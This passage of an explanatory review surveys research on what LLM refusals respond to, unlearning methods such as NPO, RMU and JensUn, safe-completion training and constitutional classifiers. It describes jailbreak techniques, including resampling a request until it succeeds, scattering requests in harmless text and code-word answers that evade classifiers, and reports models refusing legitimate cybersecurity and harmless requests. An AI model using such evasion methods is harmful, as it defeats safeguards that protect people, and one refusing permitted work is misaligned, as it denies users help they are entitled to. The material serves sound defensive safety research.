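The model refused harmful prompts equally often with or without trigger words. It refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained trigger words, though some of that gap may reflect other differences between XSTest and Alpaca. The low harm score of the harmless prompts with trigger words fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that a model can refuse a request it internally represents as harmless.

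Trigger words cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100 per cent, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. This model refused 66 per cent of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59 per cent of those without, and 12 per cent of the harmless but alarming ones. Harm mattered much more than alarming vocabulary, with regression coefficients of 2.83 and 0.55 respectively. If these groups also had 120 prompts each, chance alone could easily produce the 7-point difference between the two harmful groups.

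This is good evidence against the idea that refusal depends on a short list of words, but weaker evidence against the broader wording view. Kwon describes the comparison as stripping out trigger words, but the test compares different requests, some with those words and some without. All the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and share its blunt style, so a model that reacted to that style would produce the same result. Both models are very small, and Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

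Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that is relevant to Zhao and colleagues' work. On XSTest, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the deep layers, which Kwon first took to mean that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The two-by-two test suggested instead that refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had lowered the similarity. Low similarity alone is therefore weak evidence that the features are separate, and Zhao and colleagues' case rests more on the experiments in which they changed the activations.

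### Predicting refusals of cybersecurity requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12 per cent of them overall. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest.

Embeddings predicted individual refusals far better than keywords did, with a score of 0.827 against 0.572, so that 2.7-fold difference may not reflect keyword matching. Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, 33 per cent were refused, compared with 12 per cent for the neighbours of an answered one.

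The data do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that refusal follows meaning. An embedding also reflects a text's length, tone and sentence form, and a predictor can use any of these. The keyword method was a weak baseline because it used a list of only 11 attack words. Counts of every word in the request would have made a fairer comparison. The refusal labels are also noisy. An automatic search for stock phrases marked 50 per cent of a sample of replies as refusals, while human readers marked 35 per cent.

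One result suggests that wording affects refusal. The models refused 22 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, for instance because they belonged to the defending team. Rewriting those requests without the claim reduced refusals to 14 per cent, although the tasks were the same. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak and, if so, they were responding to evidence about intent, but mistakenly.

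### Do probes detect harm or style?

Activations raise the same problem as embeddings, because they also carry information about wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98 per cent of new prompts from the same datasets, but only between 0 and 43 per cent of harmful prompts from two other datasets, which is worse than guessing. These results suggest that the probes had learned to detect something other than harm, such as whether a prompt is a question or a command.

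Further tests support this explanation. A classifier that counted only words and short phrases was right 84 to 100 per cent of the time on familiar data. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a request about a weapon became one about bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

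Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they classified at least 96 per cent of the harmful prompts correctly and nearly all of the harmless ones. The information is therefore available to the models, even if a simple probe doesn't find it. This doesn't show that refusal uses it, because a model may be able to judge harm when asked and still base its refusals on something simpler.

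Kwon's probe weakened similarly. Its mean score was 0.97 on AdvBench prompts but only 0.49 on differently worded harmful prompts from XSTest. It still distinguished these from XSTest's harmless prompts fairly well, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance. The probe seems to pick up both harm and style. The same may be true of the directions used in HARC, since Chua and colleagues computed them from AdvBench prompts and ordinary chat prompts, which differ in style as well as harm.

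In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report that LessWrong's automated filter rejected, Maruyama and Pace tested probes for harmfulness at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The probes already scored about 0.9 near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, so they must have relied on the words in the prompts. These early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the test prompts were rewritten in different vocabulary. After safety and instruction training, scores on the rewritten prompts were high. If the result holds up, finished models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary, but a high score on prompts with familiar vocabulary can't establish this.

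### Reasoning over a written policy

The wording view starts from the fact that training examples don't determine which rule a model learns. One response is to teach the model the rule directly. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant part of its written policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the better ones. It removes the policy text from these examples before fine-tuning on them, so the model has to learn both the policy's contents and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the policy.

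In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request with a simple letter substitution. The model o1 decodes it, works out that the user wants help to avoid the police, consults the policy and refuses. A rule about the words in the prompt would not have been enough, because the alarming words appear only after decoding. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts, and that the training generalized to unfamiliar situations. But o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned at length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy.

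Tests on smaller models are less encouraging. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on policy reasoning written by stronger models. The trained models still gave unsafe answers, often after reasoning about safety. The researchers also sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer, more than half of these replies were safe.

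The unsafe replies had activations closer to those of the original model, before the policy training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick the reply least like the original model from every eight. This reduced attack success on three sets of harmful prompts by an average of 28, 31 and 35 per cent, and it also helped after reinforcement learning. The model therefore seems to keep its old behaviour alongside the new behaviour it learns in training.

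In these failures, the model recognizes the harm but doesn't reliably refuse. The failures don't depend on wording, since the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. A user could get past such a safeguard by sending the same request several times. To measure the safeguard properly, evaluators need to sample many replies to each request, because a single reply can make it look perfect or useless.

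## The view that unlearning removes the content

A model that refuses a request still contains the answer, whether it refuses because of the request's wording or because of the harm involved. Supporters of unlearning want to remove the answer from the weights, so that it no longer matters how a user asks.

*Safe Unlearning*, a 2024 study, adds a practical argument for training on answers rather than requests. Jailbreaks turn one harmful question into very different requests, but the resulting answers are mostly similar because they draw on the same knowledge. Training on answers therefore gives a developer a smaller and more stable range of text to cover than training on requests, which requires anticipating every disguise. How well this works depends on the method, because the training data and the loss limit what the resulting safeguard could respond to.

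### Running the training in reverse

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

*L*_GA = E_f[log π(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is an input from the forget set, such as a question, and *y* is the answer to be forgotten. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*, and E_f is the average over the forget set. These steps are meant to roughly undo the training steps that taught the model the material.

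The trouble is that a logarithm can fall without limit, so the loss keeps rewarding further change after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model's general ability soon drops to zero and it starts writing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

*L*_GD = *L*_GA + λ E_r[−log π(*y* | *x*)],

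where E_r is the average over the retain set and λ sets how much that set counts.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an earlier paper on making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) identified a different problem with reversal. They point out that most words in a novel are predictable from general knowledge of English. If training penalises the word "Harry" after "My name is", the model may unlearn how introductions work. If training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model may switch to "Hermione". Similarly, a model penalised for completing "Velden was born in" with "Porto" might switch to "Lisbon", or get worse at completing "was born in" in general.

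Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to predict what a model that had never read the books would say next. To estimate this, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked at which words became more likely. Let *v*_base and *v*_more be the logits of the original and the copy, meaning the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The generic prediction is the highest-scoring token in

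*v*_generic = *v*_base − α max(0, *v*_more − *v*_base),

where α is a positive number. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions with ordinary replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the model on the altered text and used its predictions as training targets for the original text.

After about an hour of computation on one graphics processor, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor and wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to break the link between Harry Potter and magic while keeping the name, which comes close to what a content-keyed safeguard requires. But the training inputs are passages from the books, so the model learns to give generic continuations after text of that kind. Eldan and Russinovich write that the method erases the text "whenever it is prompted with its context". They also expected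 it to work less well on non-fiction.

### Slowing the reversal down

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the idea of gradient ascent but makes it stop pushing once the model has forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization by keeping the worse reply of each pair, here the answer to forget, and dropping the better one. The loss is

*L*_NPO = (2/β) E_f[log(1 + ρ^β)], with ρ = π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*).

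π₀ is the model before unlearning, so ρ is the fraction of the answer's original probability that is left. The positive number β controls how sharply the pressure drops, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). At the start, ρ and the multiplier are both 1. If β is 1 and the probability of "Porto" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.009, then ρ is 0.01 and the multiplier is about 0.02, so NPO nearly stops training on that example, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength. On TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

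SimNPO removes the need for the original model. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) notes that just deleting π₀ from the method would bring back plain gradient ascent, so SimNPO controls the pressure by the length of the answer instead:

*L*_SimNPO = −(2/β) E_f[log σ(−(β/|*y*|) log π(*y* | *x*) − γ)].

|*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, σ(*t*) is 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*), and γ is a margin of zero or more. Dividing by length matters because the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens, which makes a long answer look improbable even when the model knows it well.

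Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO measure only the probability of a given string of tokens after a given input. When the forget set consists of questions and answers, as in TOFU, a model can do well on these losses by making "Porto" unlikely after questions of the trained form, but it could still describe Velden's birthplace as the city at the mouth of the Douro. The resulting safeguard might be keyed to the question, to the word "Porto" or to the fact, and the loss does not favour the last of these. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Distinguishable Deletion*, arguing that these methods treat suppressing particular token sequences as if it removed the underlying knowledge, and that nothing controls where the lost probability goes.

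### Redirecting the activations

RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, involves no answers at all. It belongs to a family called representation misdirection, and its loss compares activations at one chosen layer:

*L*_RMU = α_f E_f[‖*h*(*x*) − *s* **u**‖²] + α_r E_r[‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²].

Here *h*(*x*) is the activations of the model being trained on a piece of text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is those of the original model. **u** is a fixed random direction, *s* sets how far to push, and α_f and α_r weight the two parts. The first part pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for other text near their original values.

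The forget set for hazardous biology is text on the subject, while the WMDP test consists of multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close variant of RMU that adds the random vector to the original activations. It reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4 to 55.9. Since the training text was not made up of test questions, the model cannot have learned to react to their form. The low WMDP score is therefore better evidence of generalisation than a low score on questions used in training would be, and it suggests that RMU is keyed to the model's internal representation of a topic.

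That representation need not match the developer's idea of the topic. Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with meaningful ones, such as a direction for positive sentiment. The WMDP score still fell to 26.5 per cent, but Zephyr also recognised fewer negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5 to 43.9 per cent, even though the forget set had nothing to do with film reviews. With a random direction the share fell only to 77.1 per cent, so this side effect is much smaller in the ordinary method, though it may not be zero.

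Whether misdirection removes anything is also debatable. Dang and colleagues and the LessWrong note on RMU both explain its effect as noise obscuring the model's access to the knowledge, which is closer to suppression than to removal.

### From a few harmful answers to many

The best-known evidence that unlearning generalises comes from *Safe Unlearning*. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to unlearn harmful answers to just 20 plainly worded harmful questions, with no jailbreaks in the training. On different harmful questions, disguised with various complex jailbreaks, this training cut the attack success rate from 82.6 to 7.7 per cent. Llama2-7B-Chat, which had received about 100,000 examples of safety training, had a rate of 21.9 per cent even with an added system prompt that reminded it to be safe.

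The test questions differed from the training questions in both subject and form. The researchers attribute the result to what harmful answers have in common, including stock phrases, steps and similar internal representations, so unlearning one answer makes others less likely. In a later version of the work, they compared unlearning with training on safe replies alone, which protected well against plain questions but poorly against disguised ones. Disguising a question moved the model's representation of it into a new region, where the learned refusal no longer applied, while the representations of harmful answers stayed close together.

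This supports the view that training on answers generalizes further than training on requests. It doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge of each subject, because 20 answers could not have covered a whole subject. Some of what the model unlearned was also not harmful knowledge. In the later version, the probability of starting a reply with "Here" fell almost to zero after a harmful request but stayed above 0.9 after a question about business etiquette in Japan. The model therefore still distinguished between the two kinds of request, much as a model trained to refuse does.

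The researchers also asked the unlearned models 100 harmless questions about topics close to the unlearned answers. One model gave useful replies to 97 per cent of them and another to 99 per cent. The researchers present this as a sign of precision, which it is for ordinary users, but if harmful answers are partly assembled from harmless facts, those facts are still available. The method was also less effective where there is no definite body of knowledge to unlearn. Misleading arguments can take countless forms, biased judgements may involve no explicit knowledge, and some requests are harmful only in certain contexts. An attack that repeatedly rewrites its request also still succeeded at a considerable rate.

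Later tests found smaller gains. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, applied the method to two models that already had safety training, using a mix of prompts from six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.2 | 16.4 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5 | 15.7 |
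| JPU | 4.4 | 12.2 |

The rates without added training were far below Vicuna's, so there was less to improve. Even so, Safe Unlearning did about as well as the safety fine-tuning it was meant to surpass, and it barely changed the rate on Llama 3.

To see why such defences fail, Wang and colleagues took a model unlearned with a different method and compared the parameters activated by successful jailbreaks with those activated by plain harmful questions. The two sets hardly overlapped in the middle layers, but the processing converged again towards the final layers. The disguised requests seem to have reached the same harmful output by a route the unlearning had not changed. Their remedy, JPU, searches during training for jailbreaks that currently work and trains the affected connections to produce refusals. This makes the defence stronger, but it again requires finding the disguises, which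 unlearning was supposed to avoid. *SafeLLM* (2025) addresses a related problem by updating several layers at once, on the grounds that a harmful output can come from many interacting parts.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) assumes that no forget set can cover every harmful input, so it specifies the abilities to keep and unlearns everything else. It reports much better protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks than existing methods provide. For a model with a single job, that protection could be worth the loss of other abilities. The method offers little help for a general assistant, which has no short list of abilities to keep.

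Generalisation can also be harmful when it spreads to knowledge the developer wanted to keep. *RippleBench* (2025) measures this spread for eight unlearning methods, using about 353,000 questions arranged by their distance from the hazardous biology topics. In the original argument for Safe Unlearning, such spreading is a benefit, but in Velden's case, a request to forget her birthplace might also damage what the model knows about other botanists.

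### JensUn and the claim of lasting erasure

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, describe the forgetting produced by their method, JensUn, as "almost irreversible". It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated until it is as long as the original answer. The name comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions *P* and *Q*:

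JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure that, unlike JSD, can grow without limit. At each token of the reply, the forget loss is the JSD between the model's prediction and the next token of "No idea". The retain loss is the JSD between the model's predictions and those of the original model on the retain set.

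The choice of distance matters most at the start of training. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the correct token of "No idea". Singh and colleagues show that the initial gradient on the model's logits has size 2(1 − *q*) under KL and *q*(1 − *q*) log((1 + *q*)/*q*) under JSD. If *q* is 0.001, the sizes are about 2 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at first, because the model is still identical to the original. Under KL, the model therefore makes a large change that the retain loss does not oppose, and its general ability never fully recovers. Under JSD, the forget and retain gradients grow together.

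To test the method, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions whose answers the model should forget and 500 whose answers it should retain, on five little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They asked each forget question in many paraphrases, both alone and after other questions, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. The training data contained five paraphrases of each question, different from those used in the test. The table's first two columns of figures show the percentage of questions answered correctly. The win rate compares the quality of the model's ordinary replies with the original model's, and a rate of 0.5 means they are equal.

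| Method (Llama-3.2-3B) | Forget set, worst case | Retain set, average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 47 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6 | 45 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12 | 59 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 51 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56 | 0.48 |

JensUn is the only method in the table that forgets everything and still replies about as well as before. The "No idea" response spread very little to related questions that the model was meant to keep answering, with only 4.2 per cent of those replies being refusals or broken text. When Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on a benchmark about famous people, the unlearned model still answered 6 per cent of the direct questions in the worst case, and 17 per cent when they raised the number of people to forget from 10 to 20.

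JensUn's forget loss uses only the length of the true answer. A model that kept every fact about the Cod Wars and recognised every question about them could therefore satisfy the loss perfectly and pass the paraphrase test. The case for removal has to rest on whether the facts come back after further training. The claim of near-irreversibility is based on a run with 400 steps of unlearning, after which fine-tuning on unrelated data or on the retain set brought worst-case accuracy back to only 3 per cent. With the default 200 steps, fine-tuning on the retain set brought it back to 23 per cent, about the same as for RMU. The durability therefore depends on how long the unlearning runs as well as on the loss. Singh and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, using single English questions for the new dataset.

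### Distinguishable Deletion

Yang and colleagues think that unlearning by token suppression changes the weights but leaves the model's replies unpredictable, while refusal gives sensible replies but leaves the knowledge intact. Their method, Distinguishable Deletion, is meant to combine the advantages of both. It trains the model to have no confident answer to forget-set questions, then uses that lack of confidence to decide when to refuse.

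They measure confidence by a quantity called free energy:

*E* = −*T* log Σ exp(*z*_*v*/*T*),

where *z*_*v* is the logit of token *v*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is a temperature, which can be taken as 1. Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and gives "Porto" a logit of 20 and the rest 0. Its energy is about −20. If all the logits are 0, so that no answer stands out, the energy rises to about −11.5. The training loss pushes energy above a boundary *m*_f on the forget set and below a boundary *m*_r on the retain set:

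*L*_energy = E_f[Σ max(*m*_f − *E*, 0)²] + E_r[Σ max(*E* − *m*_r, 0)²],

with the sums running over the tokens of each answer. Ordinary training on the retain set is added to this. The boundaries come from the original model, which supplies one energy computed from the higher-scoring half of its vocabulary and another from the lower-scoring half. When the finished model answers a question, the system averages the highest energies among the answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

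Energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge. In the example, subtracting 8.5 from every logit would also raise the energy from −20 to −11.5, but "Porto" would be just as probable, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The loss alone therefore can't guarantee forgetting, but the tests give better evidence that some took place. On TOFU, a score that combines several measures of erasure, including the probability of paraphrased answers, rose from 0.16 to 9.48 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 8.71 for the best competing method. On WMDP's biology questions, the model scored 25.7 per cent, no lower than with RMU, though it kept slightly more general knowledge.

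The refusal step flagged every forget-set question in TOFU, with or without a jailbreak, and Yang and colleagues report little loss of performance under translation or further fine-tuning. These results are for the whole system, including the refusal step. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave that step out, and then only the erasure done in training protects the content.

### Training "I don't know" and gating the prompt

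Some methods sold as unlearning never aim at the knowledge. The simplest, often called rejection tuning, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase. Its loss is

*L*_IDK = −E_f[log π(*y*′ | *x*)],

where *y*′ is "I don't know". A preference version, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), also marks the true answer as the worse reply and so at least pushes it down. Rejection tuning on its own teaches a response to a set of questions, which makes it request-keyed by design. On Singh and colleagues' questions about famous people, it lowered worst-case accuracy only from 79 to 75 per cent. JensUn, which also trains towards a fixed phrase, reached 6 per cent on the same questions, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole difference.

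Prompt-gated unlearning doesn't change the model's weights. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) sort the forget set into clusters by meaning, have a language model write one plain-language rule per cluster describing what to refuse, and then discard the forget set. When a request arrives, the system measures how close its meaning is to the nearest clusters. The system answers distant requests normally, while a language model checks close ones against the relevant rules to determine whether to refuse.

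With Qwen3-14B, this system refused between 94 and 96 per cent of WMDP questions in each subject and only 3 per cent of general-knowledge questions. A simpler filter, which asked a model whether the request fell within the forbidden field, refused 47 per cent of the biology questions and 28 per cent of the general ones. Pan and Wang report that their rules also catch paraphrases and many translations, because they match meaning rather than keywords. Gates differ in how reliably they catch altered requests. In Yang and colleagues' tests on TOFU, jailbreaks reduced the share of forget-set questions that one prompt-based method detected from 77 to 32 per cent, while the share that a separate detector caught fell only from 95.5 to 95 per cent.

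Even a gate that caught every request would leave the content in the weights. Pan and Wang list it as an advantage that the operator can reverse an unlearning request by deleting its rules. Their refusal rates measure only how well the gate recognises questions. In the filter test on TOFU, the models had never learned about the invented authors, so they could not have revealed anything about them even if the gate had let every question through.

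## The view that safeguards should check the answer

Some developers think a safeguard should check what the model is about to say, whatever the user asked, because neither a question nor stored knowledge does harm until the model gives an answer. They think prompt gates, which check the request, and unlearning, which changes what the model knows, both act on the wrong thing. If the safeguard checked answers instead, Mara Velden's birth city could stay in the weights, and people could ask about it in any language, as long as no answer revealed it.

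Checking the answer works best when someone can list the protected content in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of keeping a model from revealing known secrets. The only defence that never failed was a filter that compared each answer with the list of secrets, and it was tested on 15,000 attacks. A filter on requests would have to anticipate an unlimited number of ways to phrase an attack. But most protected content can't be listed in full. A filter for "Porto" would miss "the city at the mouth of the Douro", and no list of strings covers hazardous science. Developers therefore train either the model that writes the answers or a separate classifier to judge them.

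### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) motivates it with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition. OpenAI's earlier refusal-trained model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was neutral, and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

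The first stage of training closely follows deliberative alignment, so the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. In deliberative alignment, the model had to either comply or refuse. Here it can also give a partial answer at a level of detail the policy allows, and when it refuses, it explains why and suggests an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model gives each answer a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

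*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a fully detailed hazardous answer has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the explanation. But because the scores are multiplied, greater helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. A borderline answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 would get 0.7, more than the fully compliant explanation. How often this matters depends on how low the reward model scores borderline answers for safety.

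The test in the policy on illicit behaviour is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but not in usable detail. The request still matters, because both reward models receive the prompt as well as the answer, and the policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if it would give another user the same information.

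Partial answers suit content that becomes more dangerous with detail. They don't suit Velden's birth city, because even a high-level answer such as "a coastal city in Portugal" gives most of the secret away. Suggesting alternatives also adds a risk that the reply offering one is unsafe. In *ALTSTEER*, a method for steering models towards safe alternatives, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a leakage rate, the share of such replies that are unsafe.

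### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

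In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and left them about as safe on other prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on openly malicious ones. The controlled pair's safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that adds safety information scores 2.

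Human reviewers also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table gives the results in per cent. The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100 because reviewers could declare a tie.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90 | 53 |
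| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

The newer model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

These results favour safe completions over plain refusals, but they don't establish that the safeguard is content-keyed. The researchers compared answers to a varied set of prompts and did not systematically request the same content in different ways. The gains on dual-use prompts are the closest evidence for content-keying, because the user's purpose is unclear and a model has to consider what its answer would enable.

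### What later system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model did significantly better than GPT-4o on two categories of illicit requests, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions. But when known jailbreaks were applied to requests about non-violent crime, the faster GPT-5 model avoided unsafe answers 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for GPT-4o. If the new training had made the model respond mainly to the content of its answers, disguising the request should have mattered less, and the model would probably have done better than GPT-4o on this test too.

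OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the "safe completion rate" as its main measure, which depends on whether the model's answer and actions break the policy, not on whether it refuses. OpenAI measures this rate with the surrounding classifiers switched off, so their blocking doesn't raise it.

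Astra answered safely on 99.8 per cent of severe biology prompts and 97 per cent of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3 and 91.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with Sol's 1.1 per cent. Astra's safety advantage was much larger on a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, where it resisted 97.3 per cent and Sol resisted 5.8 per cent. Sol's score is low partly because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat past models. OpenAI attributes Astra's score to robustness training, which trains the model against hostile requests. OpenAI had rewarded safe answers since GPT-5, but that was apparently not enough to make models resist these jailbreaks.

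SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. SecureBio counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal. It had noted when assessing Sol that the remaining replies can differ considerably in risk, so counting refusals is a crude measure of a safeguard that gives partial answers.

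### Classifiers that read the answer

Anthropic puts the check outside the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content to permit or restrict. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the same content appears in many forms under the same label. They train one classifier on requests and another on answers.

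The answer classifier gives a new score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Its training loss is

*L* = λ *L*_text + Σ ℓ(*y*, *p*_*k*),

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, *p*_*k* is the classifier's estimate after *k* tokens, ℓ penalises wrong estimates, and the sum runs over every position in the answer. *L*_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which λ weights. Because every partial answer carries the label of the whole, the classifier learns to predict where an answer is heading. It needs to do so because the system can't take back words that the user has already seen.

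Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field, against a prototype guarded by classifiers. They offered up to 15,000 dollars for one. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is for the request and answer classifiers together, so it doesn't show how much the answer classifier contributed.

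### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scattered a request across a longer, harmless text, and the request classifier missed it. Others had the model answer in disguised language. If a conversation had established a code word for Porto, an answer containing only the code word would look harmless to a classifier given only the answer. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation.

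They then reduced the computation required by using two stages. In the final system, a linear probe on the model's own activations screens every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The first stage can tolerate false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself.

Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange even if the harm starts late. When a harmful and a harmless exchange begin identically, the earlier loss pushes the estimate for their shared opening towards one half. The probe's loss instead gives each token a weight:

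*L* = Σ *w*_*t* ℓ(*y*, σ(*z*_*t*)), with *w*_*t* = exp(*z*_*t*/τ) / Σ exp(*z*_*s*/τ).

Here *z*_*t* is the probe's harm score averaged over the last 16 tokens, σ turns it into a probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions *s*. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A harmless opening gets a low score, so it has little effect on the loss. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange increases the loss substantially.

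In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

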